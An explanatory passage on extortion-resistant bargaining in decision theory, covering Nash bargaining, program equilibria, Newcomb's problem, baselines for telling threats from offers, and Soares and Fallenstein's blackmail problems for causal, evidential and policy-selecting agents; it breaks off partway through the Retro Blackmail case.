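# Extortion-resistant bargaining and logical counterfactuals

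## Bargaining, threats and predictors: the basic ideas

Extortion-resistant bargaining is a topic in decision theory and game theory. It concerns agents who accept deals that benefit both sides but refuse to pay when threatened, and it asks what reasoning could make that refusal rational. A threat here is a promise to do something that harms both sides unless the other side pays. The extorter makes the threat only because he expects the target to respond to it. Prediction is therefore central to the subject, since an extorter who foresees a refusal has little reason to threaten.

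Stuart Armstrong's online essay *The Blackmail Equation* gives a simple example of extortion, using a model that Armstrong credits to the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A baron has had an affair with a countess and demands money from her to keep it secret. Exposure would ruin them both. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the extorter's utility (a measure of how good the outcome is for him) and the second is the target's.

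| (extorter, target) | Target pays | Target does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Extorter reveals | (−90, −110) | (−100, −100) |
| Extorter stays silent | (10, −10) | (0, 0) |

If neither party can commit in advance, the baron stays silent and the countess keeps her money, so they end at (0, 0). Silence is better for him by 100 whatever she does, and keeping her money is better for her by 10 whatever he does. But suppose the baron can commit to one of his four tactics, revealing the affair unless she pays. She then pays, because she would lose 10 by paying and 100 by refusing, and he never has to carry out the threat. Armstrong points out that the baron could just as well threaten to burn down his own palace too, because the harm to himself makes no difference as long as the threat is credible.

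But the countess's readiness to pay also makes the threat worth making. If the baron knew that she would refuse, threatening her would commit him to a loss of 100, so he would do better to leave her alone, and she would have 0 instead of −10. If he is unsure, he stands to gain 10 if she pays and lose 100 if she refuses, so the threat is worth making only if the chance of payment exceeds 10 in 11, about 91%. The puzzle is that refusing looks absurd once the threat has been made, yet a target does better if the extorter expects her to refuse than if he expects her to pay.

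### Bargaining problems and the Ultimatum Game

The standard model of bargaining goes back to a 1950 paper by John Nash. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) restates its definitions. A bargaining problem consists of a set S of feasible outcomes and a point s. Each outcome is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂), the utilities that the two parties would get from some possible agreement. The point s = (s₁, s₂) is what they get if they reach no agreement. Roth calls it the "status quo"; another common name is the disagreement point. S must be compact and convex, which means roughly that possible gains have a limit and that the parties may also agree on a lottery between two outcomes. S must also contain an outcome that is better than s for both parties, since otherwise they have nothing to bargain about.

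Nash showed that a solution meeting four conditions must pick the outcome that maximises the product of the two parties' gains, (x₁ − s₁)(x₂ − s₂). First, rescaling either party's utility must not change which outcome is picked. Second, removing outcomes that weren't picked must not change it either. Third, symmetrical problems must have symmetrical solutions. Fourth, no other feasible outcome can be better for one party without being worse for the other.

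The result of this formula depends heavily on the disagreement point. Suppose two people who value money equally are dividing $10 and get nothing if talks fail. The product is largest at $5 each. Now suppose the first can arrange, at no cost to himself, for the second to lose $4 if talks fail. If the first takes x dollars, the product becomes x(14 − x), which is largest when he takes $7 and leaves $3. The possibility of the $4 loss gets the first person $2 more, even though the second never suffers it.

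The effect is starker with the baron and the countess. No outcome in their table is better for both than (0, 0), so by Roth's condition they have no bargaining problem when that is the reference point. If the threat moves the reference point to (−100, −100), both do better at (10, −10), so the threat has created a bargaining problem, which the payment resolves. The main question is whether the countess should accept the new reference point. She could instead judge the demand against a baseline, here the outcome that would occur if the baron did not expect to gain by threatening.

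The Ultimatum Game reduces bargaining to a single offer. An experimenter puts up $10, and one player, the Proposer, proposes how to split it. If the other player, the Responder, accepts, they divide the money that way; otherwise both get nothing. They play once, perhaps anonymously, so neither has a reputation to protect. *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, on the online reference site Arbital, reports the textbook analysis that a rational Responder accepts $1 because it is better than nothing, so a rational Proposer keeps $9. It then considers a Proposer who has simulated the Responder and knows for certain that it rejects anything under $5, which makes offering $1 pointless. As with the countess, a refusal that looks foolish once the offer is made can lead to a better offer if the other side predicts it.

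### Commitment, policies and predictors

Committing means binding yourself now to an action you may not want to carry out later. Arbital's introduction describes an extorter who sets up an automatic mechanism that will publish a secret, harming both sides, unless the target sends 10 Bitcoins. The target can no longer hope that the extorter will back down, and on the standard analysis a rational target pays.

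But targets can make commitments too. A reader of *The Blackmail Equation* asked in the comments what would stop the countess from having committed never to respond to threats. One commenter replied that whoever commits first wins, because a vow to refuse is useless against a threat that is already fixed. Another argued that "first" means nothing here, because if an agent's behaviour follows from its source code, the code already determines how the agent will answer, and others only have to find out what that answer is.

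On that view, an agent should evaluate policies, which are rules that assign an action to every observation the agent might make. The countess's policy specifies what she does if the baron threatens her. If the baron foresees her policy and acts accordingly, "pay if threatened" is worth −10 to her and "refuse if threatened" is worth 0. But if she compares the two acts after the threat has arrived, paying is worth −10 and refusing −100. The ranking reverses because her policy also affects whether he threatens her. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that agents who choose policies do better wherever the two methods differ, since a policy can always copy what an act-by-act reasoner would do, but not the reverse. They measure success across all the situations an agent might face, so a target can still lose 100 by refusing an extorter who threatens her regardless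 of her policy.

A predictor works out, perfectly or imperfectly, what an agent's algorithm will do, and then acts on that prediction. The method does not matter much, and Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, mention a mental model, notes on scratch paper and a computer simulation. They liken the agent and the predictor's model of the agent to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on the first can be fairly sure what the second displays. Occasional errors weaken this connection without removing it. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of programmers who know an agent's inner workings and foresee its choices with 90% accuracy. That accuracy would be slightly too low for the baron, because if he threatened whenever he foresaw payment and was right nine times in ten,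 he would lose 1 on average.

Programs that read each other's source code before acting are the clearest example of mutual prediction. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) illustrates them with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A program called CliqueBot cooperates only with an opponent whose code is identical to its own, byte for byte, so two CliqueBots cooperate and no defector can exploit one. FairBot is less strict and cooperates whenever it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. Two FairBots cooperate even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, guarantees that the proof they need exists. Other programs run the opponent's code, but with some small probability they act without running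 it, which keeps two of them from simulating each other endlessly.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs in which no player can gain by changing only their own, and describes reading code as a source of credible commitments. Such commitments help extorters as well as cooperators. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer restate the general result that a program equilibrium can produce any feasible payoffs that leave each player better off than the worst payoff the others could force on them. The baron can hold the countess down to −100, so a program equilibrium can produce (10, −10).

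Suppose both parties submit the same program, which checks whether the two submitted texts match. If they match, the baron stays silent and the countess pays. If they differ, the baron reveals and the countess keeps her money. Neither gains by submitting something else, so this is an equilibrium in which the countess pays. But a baron's program that is always silent and a countess's program that never pays are also an equilibrium, with payoffs (0, 0). Whether extortion succeeds therefore depends on how the parties come to have their programs, not only on whether they can read each other's code.

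### Newcomb's problem and the two standard theories

Philosophers have argued about predictors since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a problem devised by the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the predictor has been right 99% of the time. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the boxes.

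Under both standard theories, the agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the act's possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability given the act. The theories differ on what "given the act" means, which Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* presents as the central question of decision theory.

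An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act it would most like to learn it had chosen. It compares acts using ordinary conditional probability. Given that it takes only the opaque box, that box is 99% likely to be full, so the expected payoff is $990,000. Given that it takes both boxes, the opaque box is 99% likely to be empty, so the expected payoff is $11,000. The agent therefore takes one box.

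Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best causal effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. The agent's choice cannot affect a past prediction, so whatever the probability that the opaque box is full, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one. Followers of CDT therefore take both, and typically leave with $1,000. Their defenders reply that the problem rewards irrationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a conciliatory form of this reply, in which it is rational, before the prediction, to cultivate a disposition to take one box, although the act of taking one box is still irrational.

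Armstrong puts Newcomb's predictor in the same position as the baron. Each adopts a conditional plan, and the other party must treat that plan as fixed when choosing.

### Counterfactuals and the argument for them

A counterfactual is a claim about what would be the case if something false were true. Arbital illustrates this with two sentences. Anyone who knows that Kennedy was shot will agree with the first, "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did." The second, "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have," is a much stronger claim about how history would have gone. To assess the second sentence causally, one keeps the past as it was up to Oswald's decision, changes the decision, and works out what follows.

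Every choice requires counterfactual reasoning, because an agent weighs several options and takes only one. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a deterministic agent in a deterministic world. The agent's decision procedure will output exactly one action, so evaluating any other action means describing a world in which the procedure outputs something different. Conditional probability cannot always describe such a world, because it is undefined when the condition has probability zero. EDT and CDT amount to different ways of constructing these unrealised worlds.

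Given its code and input, an algorithm can no more have a different output than 2 + 2 can equal 5 (Arbital). A logical counterfactual describes what would be true if an algorithm had a certain output, even if that output is logically impossible. Supposing a different output means supposing it wherever anyone computes that algorithm, including inside a predictor's model. Logical decision theory (LDT) is the family of theories that choose the best output for one's own algorithm. It uses logical counterfactuals where CDT uses causal ones.

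The case for LDT as a defence against extortion has two parts. First, refusing threats on principle requires comparing outcomes with a world in which the threat is not made. The countess has to compare the −10 she gets by paying with 0, not with −100. Second, this comparison requires logical counterfactuals. Once she has received the threat, she cannot cause the baron not to have made it, and refusing would not be evidence that he had not. But if he threatened her because he predicted that she would pay, the threat still depends on what her algorithm outputs.

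Both parts are in dispute. On the first, the conciliatory defence of CDT also applies readily to threats. On this defence, it may be rational to become someone who refuses, and to let potential extorters know it, but once a threat has come, the only comparison relevant to the act itself is between −10 and −100. On the second, Soares and Fallenstein grant that a version of CDT that selects policies instead of acts already refuses ordinary threats, using only causal counterfactuals. They find a need for logical counterfactuals in a narrower case, where the extorter predicts from a copy of the agent's original code and no later commitment by the agent can causally influence the prediction. They also acknowledged in 2015 that nobody had yet found a fully satisfactory way to formalise the logical counterfactuals they recommended.

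## What distinguishes a threat from an offer

An agent can't follow a policy of refusing threats until it can tell them from offers, and both take the form "do this, or I will do that". The entry on coercion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "your money or your life", which could come from a robber or from a drug company selling a cure. An agent that responded to every such proposal in the same way would either never buy medicine or pay every robber.

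Vladimir Nesov's short online post *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* (2010) states the difficulty in terms of decision theory. People have an idea of a default, which is roughly what happens if the other side does nothing. Someone facing blackmail has two options, both worse than the default, and the blackmailer prefers one of them. In a trade, what the other side proposes is better than the default. But once a demand has arrived, the default can no longer happen, and Nesov asked why it should be treated differently from the many other things that will not happen. Without an answer, any restraint can count as a kindness, including a neighbour's not blowing up your car.

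Nesov guessed that "blackmail" may only describe a feeling that one should not cooperate, for reasons one cannot inspect, rather than a property of the decision problem. Someone following the maxim "don't respond to blackmail" would then rely mostly on intuition to sort situations into blackmail and trade. Making that sorting explicit requires choosing a baseline.

### What normally happens

Most of the philosophical debate goes back to Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion", which compares a proposal with the "normal or natural or expected" course of events. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of this comparison, a proposal is a threat if the option the recipient likes less would leave her worse off than she would normally be, and an offer if it would not. A robber who says he will hurt a passer-by unless she hands over her wallet is making a threat, because she would normally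 keep it and come to no harm. A travel agent who will provide a holiday only if the customer pays is making an offer, because a customer who pays nothing normally gets no holiday.

Comparing a proposal with what would normally happen works as long as everyone agrees on what is normal. Nozick imagined an addict whose usual supplier has always charged $20 for drugs and now demands that the addict beat someone up instead. This is a threat, because the addict could normally have bought the drugs. If a stranger makes the same demand on the day the supplier is arrested, it is an offer, because the addict was going to get no drugs anyway. But by this reasoning, price rises are also threats. *Coercion* (2026), an ethics-course handout on Nozick, objects that a shop that raises the price of bread after a year may be making a bad offer but surely isn't threatening anyone. Stevens (1988), in *Coercive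 Offers*, refined the comparison by asking how the proposal changes the appeal of each of the recipient's two options, but conceded that a monopolist's price rise still counts as partly a threat.

Harry Frankfurt's alternative baseline is what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. *Coercion* (2026), a companion handout, calls this the "subtraction baseline". Without the shop there would be no bread, so selling a loaf at a higher price is still an offer. Stevens pointed out that the method fails when someone threatens to withhold something. A parent who threatens to stop a child's pocket money if he misbehaves would count as making an offer, because without the parent there would be no pocket money. Frankfurt dealt with such cases by adding conditions, one of which is that the proposer demands something unfair in return, and this requires a moral judgement.

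The normal baseline has a worse defect for a target who wants to deter extortion, because an extorter can change what is normal. If he made some harm routine and then sold relief from it, each sale would count as an offer rather than a threat.

### What ought to happen

In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner beats his slave every morning, for no reason connected with the slave's behaviour. He then proposes to skip the next beating if and only if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morally ought to happen, since nobody should beat the slave or own him. When the two comparisons give different results, Nozick used whichever course of events the recipient would prefer as the baseline. The slave would prefer a life without beatings, so the proposal counts as a threat.

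Michael Gorr argued that if the recipient's preferences determine whether a proposal is a threat in hard cases, they should do so in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that customers would prefer free electricity, so Gorr's view implies that a power company threatens them whenever it proposes to cut off people who don't pay. Alan Wertheimer relied on morality alone, and counted a proposal as a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, which often means that the proposer would violate her rights.

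Blackmail is a problem for the moral baseline. Stevens observed that a blackmailer makes a threat whether she says she will tell the press about an affair or the police about a crime, even though telling the police may be her duty. According to Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers address this by counting a proposal as illegitimate when it improperly ties a legitimate act, such as reporting a crime, to an unrelated demand.

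Even with this repair, the moral baseline may show a target whether someone is wronging her, but not whether a policy of refusing would help, which is what she has to decide. The slave owner was going to beat his slave anyway, so a slave known to refuse such proposals would suffer no fewer beatings.

### What the other side would do if ignored

A commenter on Nesov's post proposed a baseline that does address the target's question. This strategic baseline, as we can call it, is what the other player would do if he did not see her as someone who responds to incentives. Another commenter objected that such a target isn't well defined, because she must respond to something, and Nesov asked which of her actions would count as not responding. One way to answer both is to fix her policy as doing whatever she would have done if no demand had come. For the countess, that means keeping her money.

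The strategic baseline can then be put as a test with two parts:

1. Would the other side do this if my policy were to ignore it?
2. Does doing it cost them anything, compared with leaving me alone?

A demand is a threat if the party making it would not otherwise take the harmful action and would be worse off for taking it. If they would take the action anyway because it benefits them, they are offering to refrain in exchange for something. Refusing a threat is effective because the party making it would lose by carrying it out.

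In the original table, the baron would stay silent if the countess's policy were to keep her money whatever he said. The baseline is therefore (0, 0), and his demand is a threat.

Now suppose a newspaper will buy the story, so revealing the affair is worth +5 to the baron instead of −100. Everything else stays the same, including the harm to the countess and the words he uses.

| (baron, countess) | Countess pays | Countess does not pay |
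|---|---|---|
| Baron reveals | (15, −110) | (5, −100) |
| Baron stays silent | (10, −10) | (0, 0) |

If the countess ignores him, the baron will reveal the affair, because he gets 5 from revealing it and 0 from staying silent. The baseline is now (5, −100). If she pays him 10 for his silence, the outcome is (10, −10), which is better for him by 5 and for her by 90. The baron is offering to sell his silence, and any price between 5 and 100 would leave both better off than exposure. A countess known never to pay gets 0 in the original case and −100 in this one.

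The new table is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation means the countess pays and the baron keeps quiet, and mutual defection means she refuses and he reveals the affair. The baron also has to make a different promise credible. In the original case, he has to convince the countess that he will reveal the affair if she refuses, although it would ruin him. With a newspaper deal, he has to convince her that he will keep quiet after she pays, although he could then make another 5 by talking.

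The baron's proposal is a threat if he would lose anything by revealing, but the less he would lose, the harder the threat is to deter. If he would lose an amount c, threatening is worthwhile for him when the chance of payment exceeds c/(10 + c). For c = 100, this is the 10 in 11 calculated earlier. For c = 1, it is 1 in 11, so the countess has to convince him that she would refuse at least ten times out of eleven.

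Another commenter on Nesov's post drew the same distinction without mentioning a default. This definition assumes that each party's preferences about one person's act do not depend on what the other person does, which is true in both tables. The proposer wants the recipient to comply, and she dislikes what he says he will do if she refuses. He is blackmailing her if he would also rather not do it, taken by itself, and making an offer if he would rather do it. By this definition, the baron is blackmailing at −100 and making an offer at +5.

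The two parts of the test usually agree, because people seldom act against their own interests for no return, but they do not always. The handout on Nozick describes an employer who announces that he will close the business if his workers vote for a union. If he would rather stay open and has bound himself to close, this is a threat. If he would rather close than deal with a union, it is not a threat on the strategic baseline, even if he hopes the announcement will sway the vote. The handout marks this version as disputed, because he still means to deter them. The awkward case is an employer who doesn't care whether he closes and makes the announcement only to influence the workers. The handout classes this as a threat, but he loses nothing by closing, so he has no reason to hold back even if he expects the workers to ignore him.

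Nesov later suggested defining blackmail as a situation the target wishes weren't happening, and said the right response is whatever makes that situation least probable, even if the response harms the target. A critic replied that this also fits the extorter, since someone who threatens nuclear war commits to a disaster to make defiance less likely. Nesov answered that the extorter can also choose not to threaten, and so controls what happens outside the confrontation, whereas the target controls only how likely the confrontation is.

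### Cases on which the baselines disagree

The table below applies each baseline to the baron's two proposals and to some harder cases.

| Case | What normally happens | What ought to happen | What the other side would do if ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron would lose by revealing | Threat | Threat, if he owes her silence | Threat |
| Baron would profit by revealing | Threat, unless she already expected exposure | Threat, if he owes her silence | Offer |
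| Slave owner's proposal | Offer | Threat | Offer |
| Selling food to the starving | Offer | Threat, if he ought to give it away | Depends on the seller |
| Firefighters' strike | Threat | Depends on what each side owes the other | Threat, perhaps by both sides |
| Taxes | Not a threat | Not a threat, if the tax is just | Threat to taxpayers as a group |
| Boulder rolling downhill | Worse than normal | Not a threat | Not a threat |

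The slave owner's proposal counts as an offer on the strategic baseline because he would carry out the beating even if he expected the slave to ignore him. This means only that a policy of refusing would not have prevented the harm, and it does not excuse him. If he had taken up daily beatings in order to sell relief from them, they would be a threat, since he would not have started beating a slave he expected to ignore him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* includes a milder example from Gorr, which has the same structure as the sale of silence. Smith offers to change his television watching, which Jones disapproves of, for a fee. Gorr would call this coercive, but on the strategic baseline it is an offer, as long as Smith would have watched anyway.

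One commenter on Nesov's post argued that selling food to starving families is extortion once they are so poor that the seller ought to give it to them. On the strategic baseline, it depends on what the seller would do if there were no chance of the families paying. If he would keep the food or sell it elsewhere, he is trading. But if he would rather feed the families than watch them starve, he is making a threat, because he is withholding food he would prefer to give, only to get their money. The commenter who proposed the strategic baseline reasoned similarly that a man who demands $1,000 to rescue a drowning child is blackmailing if he would otherwise have saved the child, but trading if he cares nothing for the child.

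The same commenter noticed that this gives people a reason to make themselves callous or even sadistic, because the more callous they are, the more of their demands count as offers. The commenter replied that such people would not have changed themselves unless they expected others to respond to incentives, so the target can apply the test to the change itself.

The test can also apply to an earlier act in David Zimmerman's case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. An employer prevents the building of boats that would let a destitute islander leave, then offers the islander very low pay. Zimmerman compares the offer with what the islander could have had without that interference. The strategic baseline leads to the same comparison if the employer blocked the boats only because he expected this to make the islander accept low pay.

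When firefighters strike, as another commenter on Nesov's post noted, the city and the union each accuse the other of endangering people. Compared with normal service, the strike is a threat. On the moral baseline, the answer depends on what the firefighters deserve, which is also disputed. On the strategic baseline, both accusations can be correct. The strikers give up wages, which they would not do if they expected the city never to yield. The city may likewise prefer paying the raise to leaving stations empty, but hold out because it expects the union to yield. Whether turning down an unfair offer is itself a threat is a further question. Firefighters who would leave for better-paid work unless their wages rise are not making a threat on the strategic baseline, because leaving would benefit them whatever the city's policy.

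The baselines conflict most sharply over taxes. People expect the state to punish those who don't pay, so punishment is part of the normal course of events. If the tax is just, punishment doesn't violate anyone's rights either. But prosecutions and prisons are expensive, and a state would have little reason to use them against non-payers if it expected that no taxpayer would ever respond to them. Enforcement is therefore a threat on the strategic baseline. In the comments on Nesov's post, a reader similarly observed that the payoff definition makes punishing a crime a form of blackmail. The person who had proposed the definition was not sure that this was a problem, and suggested reserving the word "blackmail" for threats that social conventions do not legitimise.

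The answer is different for a single taxpayer. The state might prosecute her even if it knew that she would never pay, because other people are watching, and then her refusal alone would not protect her. So the first part of the test depends on whether "my policy" means only what she would do or what everyone who reasons as she does would do. A landlord who evicts a tenant to let the flat to someone who will pay would do so regardless of the tenant's policy, so demanding the rent is not a threat.

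A driver should swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards her car, since it will keep rolling whatever her policy is and swerving will not bring more boulders down the hill. But if someone pushed the boulder because he expected drivers to swerve, it is part of a threat. Frankfurt compared two similar cases, described in the handout on Frankfurt. In one, a man on a hillside will start an avalanche if a traveller takes the left fork in the road. In the other, natural conditions will cause the avalanche. Frankfurt argued that the traveller is equally free in both. That may be right about freedom, but a policy of taking the left fork regardless might have discouraged the man, whereas it could not have changed the natural conditions.

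### Why the baseline is a counterfactual about algorithms

Whether an avalanche is a threat thus depends on what someone would have done if he had expected a different response, which the traveller cannot observe. One commenter on Nesov's post suggested a simpler baseline: what would have happened if the other person had never made contact. Nesov replied that the other person did make contact, through a more or less deterministic decision process, and asked why, if we may assume something false about that, we may not also conclude that the Moon is made of cheese. Another commenter answered that we should imagine making one small change in the extorter's brain just before the contact, so that he decides against it, and that this change would not affect the Moon.

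Nesov objected that this did not explain why the altered world should matter to someone choosing in the actual one, or exactly what to alter. For example, if we suppose that the target decides differently, we need to know whether to change other people's thoughts about her too. He warned that leaving them unchanged leads to the known failures of CDT. The other commenter replied that those thoughts should change to the extent that her properties at the time had caused them.

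That answer is not enough for the strategic baseline, which requires the countess to work out what the baron would have done if he had predicted a refusal. Altering only his brain would give him a false belief about her, and would not show her what happens if she really is someone who refuses. She needs a logical counterfactual, in which her algorithm gives a different output both when she chooses and when he predicts her choice.

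## Why causal and evidential reasoning give in

Under CDT, the countess cannot suppose that the baron's prediction changes with her choice. Under EDT she can, but only by treating her choice as evidence, which creates a different weakness. Soares and Fallenstein devised three problems that show these failures. In each, an artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market, and a researcher with a reputation for honesty wants $100 million from it. He has the agent's source code and can use it to predict perfectly how the agent will respond.

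### Evidential Blackmail

Rumours are spreading about the head of a company in which the agent has invested. The agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal, which would cost it $150 million. The researcher finds out whether there is a scandal, and predicts whether the agent would pay if he sent it a certain message. He sends the message only if either there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The message explains this procedure and asks for $100 million, without revealing whether there is a scandal.

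An EDT agent that receives the message reasons that if it pays, there must be no scandal, so it loses only the $100 million. If it refuses, there must be a scandal, and it loses $150 million. Paying is better news, so it pays. But comparing the two policies shows that paying does nothing to prevent a scandal.

| Policy | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the message comes | Message comes, agent loses $100 million | No message, agent loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
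| Refuse if the message comes | No message, agent loses nothing | Message comes, agent loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

In millions of dollars, the expected loss is 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2 for an agent that pays and 0.004 × 150 = 0.6 for one that refuses. The scandal accounts for $0.6 million of each figure. The other $99.6 million that the paying agent expects to lose goes to the researcher, and the agent gets nothing for it.

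A CDT agent refuses, because it holds fixed whether there is a scandal. If the chance of a scandal is q once the message has arrived, the agent expects to lose 150q by refusing and 150q + 100 by paying.

The philosopher David Lewis called the evidential mistake "an irrational policy of managing the news". Ellery Eells argued that EDT agents who know themselves well enough can usually avoid this mistake. Soares and Fallenstein offer Evidential Blackmail as a case that Eells's defence does not cover.

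On the strategic baseline, the researcher makes no threat, because he neither causes the scandal nor harms an agent that refuses. He only controls what the agent learns, which is enough to extract money from an agent that chooses acts by what they are evidence for. Before any message arrives, however, the same EDT agent would prefer to be one that refuses. At that point its policy gives it no evidence about the scandal, so it would compare a loss of $100.2 million from a policy of paying with a loss of $0.6 million from a policy of refusing.

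### Counterfactual Blackmail

In Counterfactual Blackmail, a researcher has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost him and the agent at least $150 million each. Once deployed, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the agent can stop it only by sending him $100 million within that time. He would gain $100 million if the agent paid and lose $150 million if it refused, so he would break even at a 60% chance of payment. But he is very cautious and deploys the virus only if he is quite sure the agent will pay.

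Once the virus is in place, a CDT agent pays $100 million to avoid losing at least $150 million. An EDT agent also pays, because refusing would now be evidence of the larger loss. The researcher foresees the payment, so he deploys the virus. If he had foreseen a refusal, he would not have deployed it, and the agent would have lost nothing.

Causal reasoning gives a different answer before the researcher has read the agent's code. If a follower of CDT is building an agent whose code the researcher will later read, the builder's choices affect what the researcher predicts, and so whether he deploys the virus. The builder should therefore make an agent that refuses to pay. A CDT agent that expects the researcher to steal its code will likewise conclude that it should make itself refuse. If it is sure that he will otherwise threaten it, it would pay up to $100 million for a way to bind itself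 to refuse. But if it misses that opportunity and the virus arrives, it pays the researcher, even though its preferences have not changed.

Predictors can also exploit a CDT agent without threatening it. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a single choice in which a CDT agent voluntarily accepts an expected loss. They extend it to a diachronic Dutch book, a series of deals at different times that together guarantee a loss.

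### Choosing policies instead of acts

The first fix is to make the agent choose as its builder would. Under policy selection, the agent compares whole policies, picks the best one, and then does what that policy prescribes for what it has observed. In Counterfactual Blackmail, the rule "pay if the virus arrives" costs $100 million and "refuse if the virus arrives" costs nothing, so the agent refuses even when it can see the virus. According to Soares and Fallenstein, the agent appears to ignore the evidence because it acts as if it cannot tell whether it is really seeing the virus or is only part of the researcher's prediction.

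They trace the idea partly to the philosopher David Gauthier, whose *Assure and Threaten* (1994) describes two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Both would do better if they helped each other harvest. But the farmer whose crops ripen first is about to sell up and move to Florida, so once he has received help, he gains nothing by returning it. If he decides each act by its consequences from that moment on, he will not return the help. His neighbour knows this and does not help him, so both harvest alone.

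Gauthier concluded that we should judge ways of deliberating rather than single acts, and count everything a way of deliberating makes possible. The farmer does better overall if he deliberates in a way that leads him to keep his word, because he can then sincerely promise to return the help. Keeping his word is therefore rational, even though breaking it would be better for him when the time comes.

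But Gauthier's account is narrower than policy selection. An agent should stick to a commitment only if she still expects to end up better off than if she had never made it. By this standard it is normally irrational to carry out a threat that has failed, and Gauthier withdrew his own earlier defence of nuclear deterrence. He accepted that a general policy of making threats could pass the test if the gains from its successes outweighed the losses from carrying out the threats that failed, but not if it included a threat whose failure would be a catastrophe. He said little about the target, beyond suggesting that "threat resistance" may be the rational response to someone who makes threats.

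Under Gauthier's test, whether a target should refuse depends on her history. Suppose a policy of refusing has already saved her from one demand for $100 million, and another extorter deploys the virus anyway. If she refuses, she loses $150 million, but without the policy she would have paid $200 million, so she should refuse. If this is the only demand she will ever face, she loses $150 million by refusing and would have lost $100 million without the policy, so she should give in. A predictor who foresees that she will give in then has reason to threaten her.

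The other source is Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), an online post that proposed what later became known as updateless decision theory. Dai modeled the world as a program that runs the agent's algorithm as one of its parts. Given an input, the algorithm works out what each possible output would lead to in every program relevant to the agent's preferences. It does not discard possible worlds just because they conflict with what the agent has observed.

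Dai illustrated this with counterfactual mugging. An agent has $100, and a predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks for the $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if he predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has seen heads can only lose by paying. But if the predictor is reliable, an agent that would pay finishes with an average of (0 + 10,100)/2 = $5,050 across the two outcomes, while an agent that would not pay finishes with $100. Dai's algorithm pays. Refusing extortion has the same structure, because the agent accepts a loss in the situation it observes to do better in others.

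In Dai's original version, the algorithm chose an output for the input it had received. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a later version that chooses the whole policy at once. For each policy f, it computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E),

where the sum runs over possible courses of events E, U(E) is the utility of E, and M(f, E) is the probability that the algorithm assigns to E if it follows f. It finds the policy with the highest total before it receives any input, and afterwards only has to look up the answer.

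Critics accept that a policy of refusing can benefit the person who has it, but deny that this makes a particular refusal rational. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, imagines two people on a desert island who can each see what the other is disposed to do. One tries to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb. The target escapes by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the threatener says he will blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Parfit thinks it would be irrational to withhold the coconut, even if the disposition to ignore threats once saved the target's life, especially if rescuers have just landed on the beach.

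Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* makes the same complaint using a case with a smaller demand. An extremely reliable but fallible predictor blackmails someone who can avoid ruin by paying $1 and is certain never to face a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks the target should obviously pay, because once the threat has arrived, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

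Policy selection takes the predictor's mistakes into account, so it does not recommend refusing in every such case. Suppose an extorter threatens everyone who would pay and, by mistake, a fraction e of those who would refuse. In Counterfactual Blackmail, refusing costs 150e on average and paying costs 100, so refusing is the better policy as long as e is below two thirds. If Schwarz's target would count ruin as a loss of $1 million, refusing a $1 demand is better only if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. The dispute with Parfit and Schwarz remains in cases where the error rate is low enough to make refusing the better policy, but a target who refuses is threatened by mistake.

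### Retro Blackmail

An agent can select policies while still using causal reasoning to judge what each policy would bring about. This combination, updateless CDT, refuses in Counterfactual Blackmail because the researcher reads code that already contains the policy, so the policy causes his prediction. Retro Blackmail removes that causal connection. The virus, the demand and the losses are the same, but events happen in this order:

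1. The researcher obtains the agent's original source code.
2. The agent, which knows the whole situation, gets a chance to modify itself so that it will refuse to pay.
3. The researcher works out from the original code whether the agent will take that chance, and whether it will pay.
4. If he is confident that it will pay, he deploys the virus.
5. The agent pays or refuses.

At step 2, the agent's possible payoffs in millions of dollars are as follows.

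| Agent's choice | Virus deployed | Virus not deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Modify itself to refuse | −150 | 0 |
| Remain willing to pay | −100 | 0 |

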